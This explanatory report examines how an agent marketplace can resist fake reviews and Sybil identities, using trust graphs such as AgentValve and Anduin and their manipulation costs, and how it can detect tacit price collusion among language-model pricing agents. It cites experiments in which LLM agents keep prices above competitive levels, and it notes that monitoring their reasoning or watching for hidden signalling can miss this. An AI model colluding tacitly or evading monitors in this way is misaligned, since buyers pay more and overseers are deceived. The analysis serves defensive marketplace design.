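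Using the median score instead of the average would make ratings harder to manipulate, because an attacker would have to supply about half of the reviews to control the median. But rated agents averaged only two reviews on Ethereum, four on Base and seven on BNB Smart Chain, so an attacker would still need very few.

Cheap score manipulation is a problem only if someone can profit from it. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of pushing its score past 90. That past income may differ from what a fraudster could gain, and the study did not measure whether false scores had cost anyone money.

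At least 98.7% of the reviews on each blockchain offered no evidence of a transaction, citing neither a payment nor a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the type of payment that x402 uses for the digital dollar USDC. Some of them may have paid in another way or used a free service, but the marketplace cannot verify this.

### Reviewers with a common funder

A new blockchain account usually needs another account to send it some of the blockchain's currency so it can pay fees. Xiong and colleagues used these first payments to look for reviewers under common control. If account A was the first to fund B, and B was the first to fund C, they put B and C in the same group. They also linked reviewers on different blockchains if the same address had funded them. They flagged reviewers who shared a funder in this way.

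Removing the flagged reviews left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no reviews. Among agents that still had some, the flagged reviews had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain.

Two reviewers can share a funder without being the same person. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which sends it from its own account, so two strangers paid from that account would have the same first funder. The method excludes funders that are smart contracts (programs on a blockchain), but exchanges often pay from ordinary accounts. A company that covers its customers' first fees could also make them look connected. Without a test on reviewers known to be independent, nobody can say how many flags are wrong.

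The method can also miss attackers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts then made no further transactions. The shared-funder rule would not link these accounts because it excludes smart contracts. The researchers linked them by tracing the funding transactions back to the operator.

A shared funder is the strongest evidence against reviewers when the group is large and its members also behave alike. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews of only 312 agents. These were about three quarters of all reviews on that blockchain, and 73% of them gave the same score of 70. This looks automated, whoever owns the accounts. A shared funder is much weaker evidence against two reviewers who have each written one ordinary review.

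The marketplace could limit the damage from wrong flags by capping each group's total influence instead of deleting its reviews, as Xiong and colleagues recommend. Reviews from two honest strangers who used the same exchange would still count, but for less. If thousands of honest reviewers used that exchange, however, the cap would discard most of their input.

The reviews would be a poor basis for admission even if every flag were wrong, because hardly any cite a transaction and a new review costs at most a few cents.

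### Why counting fails

Averages and simple counts treat every identity as a separate person. As Douceur showed, one party can create any number of identities when no authority checks them. Counting customers instead of reviews doesn't solve this, because a dishonest seller can create a thousand buyers and have them pay its own agent. The seller keeps the money and loses only the fees.

A more careful ranking would also consider who the customers are and how well the work turned out. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes AgentRank-UC, which adapts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It calculates one score from how often other agents use an agent and another from the results they report, then combines the two. In a simulation, a group of 5 to 10 dishonest agents called one another repeatedly to appear popular. Of the methods tested, a ranking based on usage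 alone gave this group the most weight, and AgentRank-UC gave it much less.

The simulated attackers inflated their traffic but didn't lie about the results. A real attacker could also have fake customers report excellent work. AgentRank-UC gives every agent a small starting score so that newcomers are visible. If these scores are equal, an attacker with 900 of 1,000 identities gets 90% of the starting total before doing anything else.

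A *trust graph* avoids this weakness by measuring how much trust reaches a group of identities, however many there are. It is a network whose links record how much trust or money one participant has extended to another. Each link has a capacity, such as $10. To decide how far the accounting firm can trust an unfamiliar seller, software calculates the *maximum flow*, the most that could pass from the firm to the seller along all routes combined without exceeding any link's capacity.

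A *cut* is a set of links that every route has to cross, so the flow can't exceed the combined capacity of those links. An attacker can add any number of identities and links on its own side of the cut without increasing the flow, because honest participants haven't extended any more trust across it.

### How AgentValve limits losses

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a trust graph to decide which payments to allow. In its example, A and C are honest agents, and B is a dishonest one with four fake identities. Only two links lead from the honest agents to B's side, each with a capacity of 10. If the units are dollars, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk on B's side at any one time. B can't raise that limit by creating 10,000 fake identities or links worth $1,000 between them, because every payment from an honest agent has to pass through those two links.

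The limit works only if two payments can't use the same capacity at once. AgentValve therefore reserves capacity on every link along a payment's route. Suppose a buyer pays $8 through a link with a capacity of $10:

| Event | Available | Reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $10 | $0 |
| The buyer pays $8 | $2 | $8 |
| The buyer gives positive feedback | $10 | $0 |
| The buyer gives neutral feedback or misses the deadline | $10 | $0 |
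| The buyer gives negative feedback | $2 | $0 |

The last three rows are alternatives. Positive feedback also creates an $8 link directly from the buyer to the seller, or adds $8 to an existing one. Negative feedback permanently removes the $8 of capacity. The seller receives the money immediately, so the system only limits honest buyers' further losses and doesn't refund a cheated buyer.

Negative feedback gives dishonest buyers a way to do damage. A hostile buyer could make purchases through honest agents' links and then complain about good service, using up capacity that honest buyers need. AgentValve limits this damage in two ways. A buyer can create a link into the honest part of the network only by paying an honest seller and giving positive feedback, and the link's capacity equals the payment. Each route can also have at most *H* links. A hostile buyer's route needs at least one link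 to enter the honest part, which leaves at most H − 1 links between honest agents. This gives the second bound:

capacity destroyed ≤ (H − 1) × money paid to honest sellers

If routes can have six links, a hostile buyer who has paid honest sellers $10 can destroy at most $50 of capacity between honest agents. The attack may cost the buyer less than $10, because the buyer received something for the money and may have been refunded. A hostile buyer can also tie up capacity without complaining, by repeatedly making payments and letting the feedback deadline pass.

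A trust graph needs initial links, because nobody can buy anything through a network without them. AgentValve starts with *TrustRoots*, participants assumed to be honest, who receive links with fixed capacities at launch. A new seller can then pay a non-refundable fee to get a link of equal value from a TrustRoot, up to that TrustRoot's budget. With a $20 fee, a fraudster would have to spend $20 to put $20 of honest buyers' money at risk. New buyers can make their first payment through a TrustRoot.

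Somebody has to choose the TrustRoots, so AgentValve still needs an authority, which is the requirement Douceur identified. On a marketplace, the operator would be the obvious one to choose them.

The bounds are mathematical results, and their main practical drawback is that the system refuses many payments. Zhang and colleagues built a graph of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions. Of 100 sampled payments, 44 could not be made through any combination of routes. The system allowed 50 when it could split a payment among up to eight routes of up to ten links each, and 41 when limited to four routes of up to six links. The sampled payments were no larger than about $12, so a $60 toner order would probably fail more often. In simulated networks with more links, nearly all payments succeeded under the looser limits.

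Longer routes allow more purchases but also let a hostile buyer destroy more capacity. Each common payment costs about $0.04–$0.21 in network fees, which is reasonable for a $60 order but far too much for a one-cent price lookup.

### How Anduin ranks sellers

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build a trust graph from payments agents have already made, so buyers and sellers don't have to adopt a new system. They did this work at Circle, which issues USDC. Most x402 payments use USDC, so Circle would benefit if agents could buy from strangers more safely.

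The data cover 66 million x402 payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

Anduin looks for customers in common. If the accounting firm already buys from seller P, and another customer of P also buys from seller Q, that customer connects the firm to Q. Suppose the firm has paid P $4. Two other customers have each bought from both sellers. One has paid $8 to each seller, and the other has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three rules for calculating Q's rating:

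- The flow rule calculates the ordinary maximum flow. All the trust has to pass through the firm's $4 payment to P, so Q scores 4.
- The summed rule lets each customer use the firm's $4 separately. The first contributes 4 and the second contributes 1, so Q scores 5.
- The amplified rule multiplies the $4 by the number of customers in common, which gives a shared capacity of $8. The first customer can now contribute up to 8, so Q scores 8.

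To test the rules, Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from 90 days of payments. They then looked at 813 buyers who went on to pay an established seller for the first time, and checked whether each rule had ranked that seller first. They also added a dishonest seller to the data and calculated the cheapest way for it to use fake buyers to reach the top of all 813 buyers' lists.

| Ranking rule | Ranked the buyer's next seller first | Cost of reaching first place | Cost of reaching the top five | Cost of reaching the top ten |
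|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $848 |
| Number of customers in common | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $100 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $1,701 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $961 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $1,145 |

The amplified rule predicted buyers' choices about as well as counting customers in common did, but reaching first place cost 23 times as much under the amplified rule. The ordinary flow rule predicted poorly because many sellers' scores reached the limit set by the buyer's own spending, which left 78% of buyers with tied sellers.

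Ranking sellers by usage count put the buyer's next seller first about as rarely as the flow rule did. It was the most expensive ranking to manipulate to reach first or fifth place, because the most popular sellers had received millions of payments. The flow rules were more expensive to manipulate only for places further down the list.

Manipulating the amplified rule cost $8,259, or 20% of the 813 buyers' total spending. Deceiving one buyer is much cheaper. Reaching first place for the largest buyer cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending, which wouldn't deter a fraudster who expected to take $5,000 from a single order. The attacker also spends most of this money on real services from honest sellers and may be able to use or resell them.

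The accuracy figures measure only how well each rule predicted which seller a buyer chose next, so ranking a fraudulent seller first counted as a success if the buyer chose that seller. Payments are also limited evidence that buyers were satisfied, since 51% of the buyer–seller pairs had only one payment between them.

Anduin assumes that an attacker controls none of the sellers a buyer already knows. If so, a dishonest seller's score can't be higher than the amount the attacker has paid to honest sellers. If the assumption is wrong, the two more accurate rules, summed and amplified, lose much of their protection. Suppose the accounting firm once paid $1 to a seller that the attacker secretly owns. The attacker can create 1,000 fake buyers and have each pay that seller and a second one it also owns, so the attacker keeps all the money except fees. Under the summed or amplified rule, each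 fake buyer can add $1 to the second seller's score, raising it to 1,000. The 2,000 payments incur about $34 in fees at the study's rate of 1.7 cents each. Under the ordinary flow rule, the firm's $1 payment would limit the score from this route to 1.

### Where a good record isn't enough

A record of past conduct can replace approving every agent separately, but somebody still has to choose the first participants to trust. In AgentValve these are the TrustRoots, and in Anduin they are the sellers that each buyer already knows. Newcomers have no record, so Anduin can't rate a seller until a customer in common has paid it, and it can't rate any sellers for a buyer who has never bought anything. The marketplace would have to admit these agents provisionally or rely on other evidence.

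Many established agents have too little history as well. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 ERC-8004 identities and 527,270 reviews on 3 August 2026. The Base blockchain had about ten reviews per identity, but BNB Smart Chain had only one for every 20 identities. Combining records from different blockchains may not help much. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the agents' scores on the two were almost uncorrelated.

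The marketplace would also have to adapt these methods to admit buyers such as the toner agent, because in AgentValve and Anduin, buyers decide whether to trust sellers. The marketplace might record how much credit each seller had given a buyer and whether the buyer had paid. Neither study tests this, and sellers may not want to reveal their customers to competitors.

The hardest case is a seller that behaves well until it receives a large order. Suppose an agent sells toner honestly to 100 buyers for $60 each, and all of them give positive feedback. Under AgentValve, these sales raise the seller's limit to $6,000, so it can then accept up to $6,000 of new orders and deliver nothing without exceeding the limit. If it made a 5% profit on the honest sales, it also earned $300 while building its record.

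The limit also caps only the amount at risk at any one time. Zhang and colleagues point out that if buyers don't discover a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system restores the seller's capacity and the seller can cheat again. With a limit of $20, five undetected frauds could cost buyers $100. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to complain but would also keep honest sellers' capacity reserved for longer.

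Anduin doesn't limit the size of a payment, so a buyer using it would need a separate spending cap. Under ERC-8004, identity tokens are transferable and reviews are tied to the agent's number, so a fraudster can buy an agent with good reviews instead of building a record.

The marketplace could make this kind of fraud less attractive by letting trust grow more slowly than sales. If the toner seller earns $300 a month, a $6,000 fraud is worth 20 months of honest profit. If only a tenth of each sale counted towards the seller's limit, the fraud would be worth $600, or two months' profit. That should deter a seller that wants to stay in business, but not one that already plans to leave.

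## Collusion between agents of different owners

A limit on agents per principal can stop one party from bringing in many agents, but it doesn't help when the agents have different owners. Suppose two independent companies sell toner on the marketplace, each through its own pricing agent. Both companies have verified legal identities and clean records. Even a perfect identity check would not detect a problem if both agents charged $60 for a cartridge that competition would bring down to $50.

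*Collusion* is coordination between agents of different owners that harms others or breaks the platform's rules. In an *open agreement*, for example, one agent proposes a price of $60 and the other accepts. *Tacit coordination* needs no messages, because each agent can see the other's prices and learn that if it cuts its price, the other soon will too. Agents could also use *hidden signalling*, coordinating through messages that look ordinary to a monitor.

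*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that competition law already covers companies that explicitly agree to collude through software. In most jurisdictions, however, a company doesn't break the law just by adopting pricing software that ends up coordinating tacitly with a rival's. A marketplace can set stricter rules, but it has to base them on something it can observe.

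### A pricing game with two sellers

Suppose 100 firms each buy one cartridge a week and will pay up to $60. Their agents choose the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal. A cartridge costs each seller $30, and each can charge $60 or $50. Their weekly profits, before the marketplace's commission, are:

| | Seller B charges $60 | Seller B charges $50 |
|---|---|---|
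| Seller A charges $60 | A earns $1,500, B earns $1,500 | A earns $0, B earns $2,000 |
| Seller A charges $50 | A earns $2,000, B earns $0 | A earns $1,000, B earns $1,000 |

If the sellers meet only once, each earns more by charging $50, whatever the other does. They therefore earn $1,000 each, although they could have earned $1,500.

Repeated sales change the calculation. Suppose each agent charges $60 until the other undercuts it, then charges $50 forever. An agent that undercuts gains $500 in the first week and loses $500 in every later week. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar earned next week. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, show that high prices are stable in this kind of game if, for both sellers,

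δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

where *D* is the profit from undercutting, *C* is each seller's profit when both charge the high price, and *N* is each seller's profit when both charge the low one. For the toner sellers, the threshold is 500/1,000, or 0.5. An agent that values next week's dollar at 90 cents would lose future profits worth $4,500 by undercutting for a gain of $500.

Most businesses that expect to stay open will value a dollar earned next week almost as much as a dollar today, so they easily meet this condition. An agent instructed to maximise only this week's profit does not. Even when the condition is met, high prices can last but aren't guaranteed, because charging $50 every week is also stable. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict which outcome a particular pair of agents will reach.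 Researchers have therefore turned to experiments.

### From learning algorithms to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied Q-learning algorithms that try different prices and keep a running estimate of how profitable each one is. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it by temporarily cutting its own, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

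Such algorithms need long and costly training, which made some researchers doubt that sellers would use them. Language models don't have this problem. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets, even though the agents couldn't exchange messages.

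Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected prices, which were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues also rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the next step again. The agent then set a substantially higher price, which is good evidence that concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices. In an August 2026 revision, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

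### Experiments with newer models

Keppo and colleagues tested how much collusion depends on the agents being alike. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 periods, with agents built on a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, the increase was 57%.

The study reports that the increase almost disappeared with five sellers. But it compares every market with the competitive price for two sellers, about $1.47, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last column instead uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the study's demand formula.

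| Sellers | Average price | Increase reported | Increase over the competitive price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

More competition still helped, but less than the reported figures suggest. The five sellers also never settled on a stable price, so their figure is the average of the lowest prices at the end of the runs.

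Some differences between two agents reduced collusion. The price increase fell from 22% to 10% when one agent optimized only for immediate profit, and to 7% when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm cut the increase to between 2% and 8%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices. With GPT-5-mini, prices were still 42% too high when one agent had less data, so these differences may reduce collusion less with more capable models.

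In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put models from different companies in the same market. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods, and each mix of models was run 20 times. The table shows the sellers' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit they would make under competition and 100% is the profit they would make if one company controlled all four. The competitive price was 1.33, and a cartel's most profitable price was 2.05.

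| Models in the market | Share of the cartel's extra profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices usually drifted so high that buyers left, which was worse for buyers than a cartel would have been. Lee used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so the ranking may not apply to stronger models. Still, the results show that mixing models can raise prices as well as lower them.

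How a seller connects a model to the market also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues compared two types of agent. The first saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. The second received summaries of its own profits and updated its pricing only occasionally. Agents of the first type could keep prices high when they faced one another, even where every buyer chose the cheapest seller, while agents of the second type moved towards competitive prices.

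All these experiments used simulated buyers. They show that independent agents can reach high prices without an agreement, but not how often this happens on real marketplaces.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market concerns older pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Stations with no local competitor didn't increase their margins after adopting it. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

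The published abstract gives no percentage, but Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, put the increase at roughly 15% for adopting stations overall and almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. Earlier drafts had lower estimates for two-station markets where both stations adopted, at nearly 30% in Assad and colleagues (2020) and about 38% in Assad and colleagues (2021).

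These estimates are uncertain partly because nobody outside the companies knew which stations used the software. The researchers inferred which ones did from sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. They also couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same program.

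The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market, but it isn't evidence about language models. Its data end in 2018, before companies sold pricing agents built on such models. The software it describes learned from petrol sales, and according to the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted it. When the language models in Lee's experiment settled on a price, they usually did so within 30 periods. German stations also have to report price changes to a public database in real time, which makes it unusually easy for rivals to monitor one another.

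### What admission rules can do

A marketplace could ask every seller which company runs its pricing agent, which model it uses and whether the same operator sets prices for competitors. A shared operator is a particular concern because it may see several rivals' private data. Clark and Ershov describe how such an operator could be the hub of a cartel even if the sellers never contact one another. The marketplace can check the operator's name when the agent signs its requests, but it will often have to rely on the seller to report the model truthfully. Given Bichler and colleagues' findings, it should also ask what price history the agent sees and how often it changes prices.

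The marketplace could then cap the share of toner sales that one operator or model may price. A cap on operators limits how much private data any one company can combine. The case for a cap on models is weaker. In Lee's four-seller market, a 50% cap would allow two Gemini and two Claude sellers, the most collusive mix in the experiment. A 25% cap would require four different models, a mix that brought profits close to the competitive level. The four-model mix was the only one significantly less collusive than the same-model markets, and after correction for multiple comparisons, that result depended on the statistical test.

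The platform could also require sellers to keep logs as a condition of entry. For each price change, the log should record the agent's instructions, the data it received and the price it set. The agent's own explanation isn't enough. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and found that monitoring a model's written reasoning can't be the only safeguard, because even a model that described its reasoning accurately could keep prices above the competitive level.

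The marketplace could also require sellers to instruct their agents not to collude, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In the GPT-5-mini test by Keppo and colleagues, such an instruction lowered prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a warning only partly solved the problem with DeepSeek-V3.1. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits worked better and brought prices close to the competitive level. The marketplace could include such damages in its terms, but it would first have to estimate the competitive price.

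*Structured bids* would make it harder for agents to explicitly agree to fix prices, because they would fill in fields such as price, quantity and delivery date instead of exchanging free text. This wouldn't prevent tacit coordination, which agents can do through prices alone.

The marketplace could go further and keep each quote secret from other sellers. If a seller notices a rival's price cut only with probability *ρ*, Keppo and colleagues show that the patience needed for collusion rises to

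(D − C) / (D − C + ρ × (C − N))

For the toner sellers, the threshold equals 1/(1 + ρ). If they notice one cut in ten, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. That still wouldn't stop sellers who value next week's dollar at 99 cents, so the quotes would have to be almost completely secret. Sellers could get around that secrecy by posing as buyers and asking one another for quotes.

Admission rules also affect how many sellers there are. The most effective measure in Garra's experiment was adding a seller that set prices at random. But when Keppo and colleagues added a third patient agent to a market of two, prices rose. A new seller is therefore most likely to help if it sets prices independently of the others. Strict entry checks that keep such sellers out may reduce fraud but make collusion easier for sellers already admitted.

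### Detecting collusion across many agents

A marketplace can see every seller's prices, so it can look for patterns that no seller's own controls would reveal. It might flag products whose prices stay the same when costs fall, or sellers that always change their prices together.

Honest agents can produce the same patterns. If the wholesale price of toner rises by $5, independent sellers will probably all raise their prices. Agents built on the same model may also make the same choice without any contact. In Lee's experiment, Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model, before seeing a rival's price, so four Gemini sellers would have looked like a cartel in the first period.

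Even a fairly accurate test would produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose sellers collude on 10 of 1,000 products, and a test detects nine of these but also flags 5% of the other 990. The test would flag about 59 products, and only nine of them, or about 15%, would involve collusion. A flag is therefore poor grounds for suspending a seller, though it can justify asking for logs.

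The marketplace can get better evidence by testing how agents respond to a price cut. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators run pricing software in simulated markets before sellers use it and flag any program that punishes price cuts in order to keep prices high. The marketplace could do this in its sandbox. But an honest seller may also match a rival's lower price immediately, so the test would have to check whether prices later return to a high level.

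It could also miss collusion that no longer depends on punishment. After the first 30 periods in Lee's markets, Gemini agents lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. Prices stayed high because the agents had mostly stopped changing them. Profits are also an unreliable sign of collusion, since the GPT sellers charged more than a cartel would but earned less than they would have under competition.

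### Whether to require a mix of agents

Diversity rules could make collusion harder, because tacit coordination seems to work best when all sellers behave in compatible ways. In the petrol study, margins in small markets rose only when every station had adopted the software, and in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, an algorithm of a different type largely prevented high prices. Diversity rules could also limit the effect of errors, since a flaw in an agent that sets most of a marketplace's prices could affect all those prices at once.

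The main objection is that caps penalise an agent for being popular, even if sellers chose it because it works well. If 60 of 100 toner sellers use the same honest agent and the cap is 25%, 35 of them have to switch. The marketplace has to decide which ones, and the small sellers among them may have no good alternative.

Caps are also easy to evade. An operator can offer the same agent under several company names, or use a slightly modified copy of an open model that the marketplace may not recognise as the same model. The cap would then mainly restrict sellers who report their software honestly.

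These objections rule out a general cap on models, especially because some mixes of models raise prices. A cap on operators is easier to justify when a product has only a few sellers and one company's software sets most of the prices and has access to competitors' private data. In other cases, disclosure and monitoring would burden honest sellers less and would show whether a cap is needed.

### Who gains from high prices

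In the toner game, raising the price from $50 to $60 costs the 100 buyers an extra $1,000 a week, which the two sellers share. The gains may be less equal when the sellers use different models. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini usually kept prices high, but its partners often charged slightly less and took more of the sales. With two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and the DeepSeek sellers earned more. If the marketplace penalised only the seller that led prices up, it might punish the one that gained least.

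Operators can gain too, since an agent that raises its customers' margins is easier to sell. The marketplace can also gain. If it charges a 10% commission, it earns $500 a week from toner at the lower price and $600 at the higher one. The buyers in this example keep buying at the higher price. In Lee's market some buyers leave as prices rise, but the prices and quantities there imply that a percentage commission would still bring in about 20% more at the cartel's price than at the competitive one.

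A marketplace has some reason to stop collusion if buyers can easily switch to a strong competitor. In the toner example, the marketplace would lose money from the higher price if more than 16 of the 100 buyers left. A dominant marketplace has much less reason to act, and the admission formula doesn't correct this because it leaves out buyers' losses.

A fixed fee for each order would remove the marketplace's direct gain from collusion. In Lee's market, sellers make about 22% fewer sales at the cartel's price, so a marketplace paid per order would lose income. Keppo and colleagues cite research showing that platforms can destabilise collusion by steering buyers towards cheaper sellers. A marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale has little financial reason to do this, so buyers would be better protected if an outside auditor could also examine the pricing data.

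## Provisional entry, limits and removal

Banning a dishonest agent from a marketplace achieves little if its owner can open a new account the next day. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called *whitewashing*. MIT computer scientists Ford and Strauss blame the problem on how easily people can discard online identities rather than on anonymity itself.

A platform that can't recognise returning offenders has to treat every newcomer as a possible one. It can still admit newcomers through *provisional entry*, in which it sets tight limits on an agent at first and relaxes them in stages as the agent builds up a good record.

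### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community whose members can change names for free. In each round, members meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. After every round, some members leave and the same number join.

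If nobody can change names, a simple rule keeps almost everyone honest. The rule is to cheat anyone who broke it in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. It fails when name changes are free, because a member can cheat, collect the extra point and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates. Members could instead agree that everyone will stop cooperating after any cheating, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for the whole community.

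The model's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members, who may cheat them. Suppose a tenth of the members leave after each round. An established member gains 1 point by cheating, so returning under a new name must lose them at least 1 point on average to keep established members honest with one another. In a large community, the formula implies that this requires established members to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds.

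These dues fall on honest newcomers too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. When a tenth of members leave each round, the average member stays for ten rounds and loses about half a point out of a possible ten. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large community where members occasionally make mistakes. The burden is uneven, because members who stay for a long time recover some of their dues from later newcomers, while someone who joins to make a single purchase recovers none.

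Real communities put newcomers at a disadvantage in various ways. On eBay, a seller might send goods to an established buyer at once but wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear. Similarly, according to Agent Community, Cloudflare's programme for verified bots requires a minimum volume of traffic and removes inactive bots until their traffic returns. An agent that buys toner once a month might never meet the minimum.

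One of the model's results counts against provisional entry. Friedman and Resnick found that starting newcomers with low stakes is less efficient than dues that established members receive, because with low stakes the newcomer loses out and no one else benefits. Their model is about deterrence, however. In a marketplace, low stakes also cap what a fraudster can take, even if the fraudster doesn't care about keeping a good record.

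### What a cap on losses changes

If limits reduce the possible loss from $500 to $20, the marketplace's break-even point rises from about 0.4% to 2/(2 + 20), or about 9%. The marketplace could then admit a group of newcomers in which one in twelve was harmful and still make money.

A cap on losses can allow orders that an equal cap on spending would block. The accounting firm's prepaid $60 order puts only $20 at risk, but a $20 spending cap would block it, and the marketplace would earn nothing from it.

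The 9% figure holds only if the cap covers all of a principal's identities, including those used one after another. A fraudster with 25 accounts can still take $500. One who returns under a new name ten times can take $200, which lowers the break-even point to about 1%. The marketplace therefore needs a way to apply limits per principal, such as verified legal identities or personhood credentials. Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version of personhood credentials, an anonymous identifier that each person could obtain only once in each community.

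### What each limit contains

The marketplace can restrict a new agent in several ways, each of which leaves some kinds of harm untouched.

| Limit | Harm it contains | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Fraudulent orders, false listings, hostile posts | Copying of the catalogue |
| Rate limit | Floods of requests, orders or posts | A single large fraud |
| Spending limit | Large unpaid or disputed orders | Harm unrelated to payment, such as false reviews |
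| Escrow (a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive) | Sellers that don't deliver, buyers that don't pay | False claims about the condition of the goods |
| Delayed settlement (the seller waits some days for the money) | Fraud that buyers discover during the wait | Fraud that they discover later |
| Human approval | Large or unusual orders | Harm spread over many ordinary-looking orders |
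| Circuit breaker (software that pauses activity when, say, refunds per hour pass a set level) | Sudden failures across many agents | Slow fraud |

Rate limits matter more for agents than for people because agents can act faster. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, the social network for agents, documents coordinated campaigns that could produce thousands of posts in minutes. A limit of ten posts an hour for each principal would stop such a campaign.

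These limits also burden honest users. Friedman and Resnick note that escrow services add significant transaction costs. With delayed settlement, a seller that ships 100 cartridges a week at $60 each and waits two weeks for payment is always owed $12,000. An attacker who knows what triggers a circuit breaker could also trip it deliberately to halt honest trade.

Human approval helps only if it covers the actions that matter. Tenable reported that an agent on Moltbook needed human approval to send private messages but not for most other functions.

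### A ladder for the marketplace

The marketplace could combine these limits into four levels. The figures are illustrative, and a real marketplace would set them based on its own losses.

| Level | Evidence required | Powers granted | Grounds for moving up | Grounds for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | None | Read the catalogue at a limited rate | Principal opens an account and authorises the agent | Ignores requests to slow down |
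| Trial | One account per principal and a current delegation credential | Prepaid orders of up to $60, with at most $20 at risk | Five completed orders over 60 days and no upheld complaint | Tries to exceed its authority |
| Regular | Good trial record and a known operator | Orders of up to $500, with at most $200 at risk, and posting reviews | Principal proves its legal identity and passes a credit check | Upheld complaint or a sudden change in behaviour |
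| Credit | Verified legal identity and attestation of the agent's software | Orders of up to $5,000 on credit, with human approval of the first | None | Late payment or expired evidence |

The toner agent would enter at the trial level, because the office manager can open an account, authorise the agent and pay in advance. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home could do the same.

The higher levels require stronger evidence because the marketplace can tolerate a smaller share of harmful principals there. If it earns $10 from an honest regular customer's order and could lose $200 to a harmful one, it breaks even when about 5% of principals are harmful. The break-even share is 9% at the trial level and 0.8% for the earlier $5,000 order on credit.

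A good record can provide some of this evidence. Suppose 5% of agents on trial are harmful, and each harmful agent cheats on half of its orders. After five orders, about 0.16% of the agents with clean records would be harmful, which would be low enough even for credit. But if the harmful agents all behave well until they get credit, 5% of the agents with clean records will still be harmful.

The dues in Friedman and Resnick's model suggest that, to deter patient fraudsters, reaching a level should cost at least as much as cheating there would bring in. A fraudster who buys five cartridges and resells each at a $10 loss gets a clean record for $50, far too little to protect $5,000 of credit. The ladder therefore requires a verified legal identity at that level, so the marketplace can pursue the debt.

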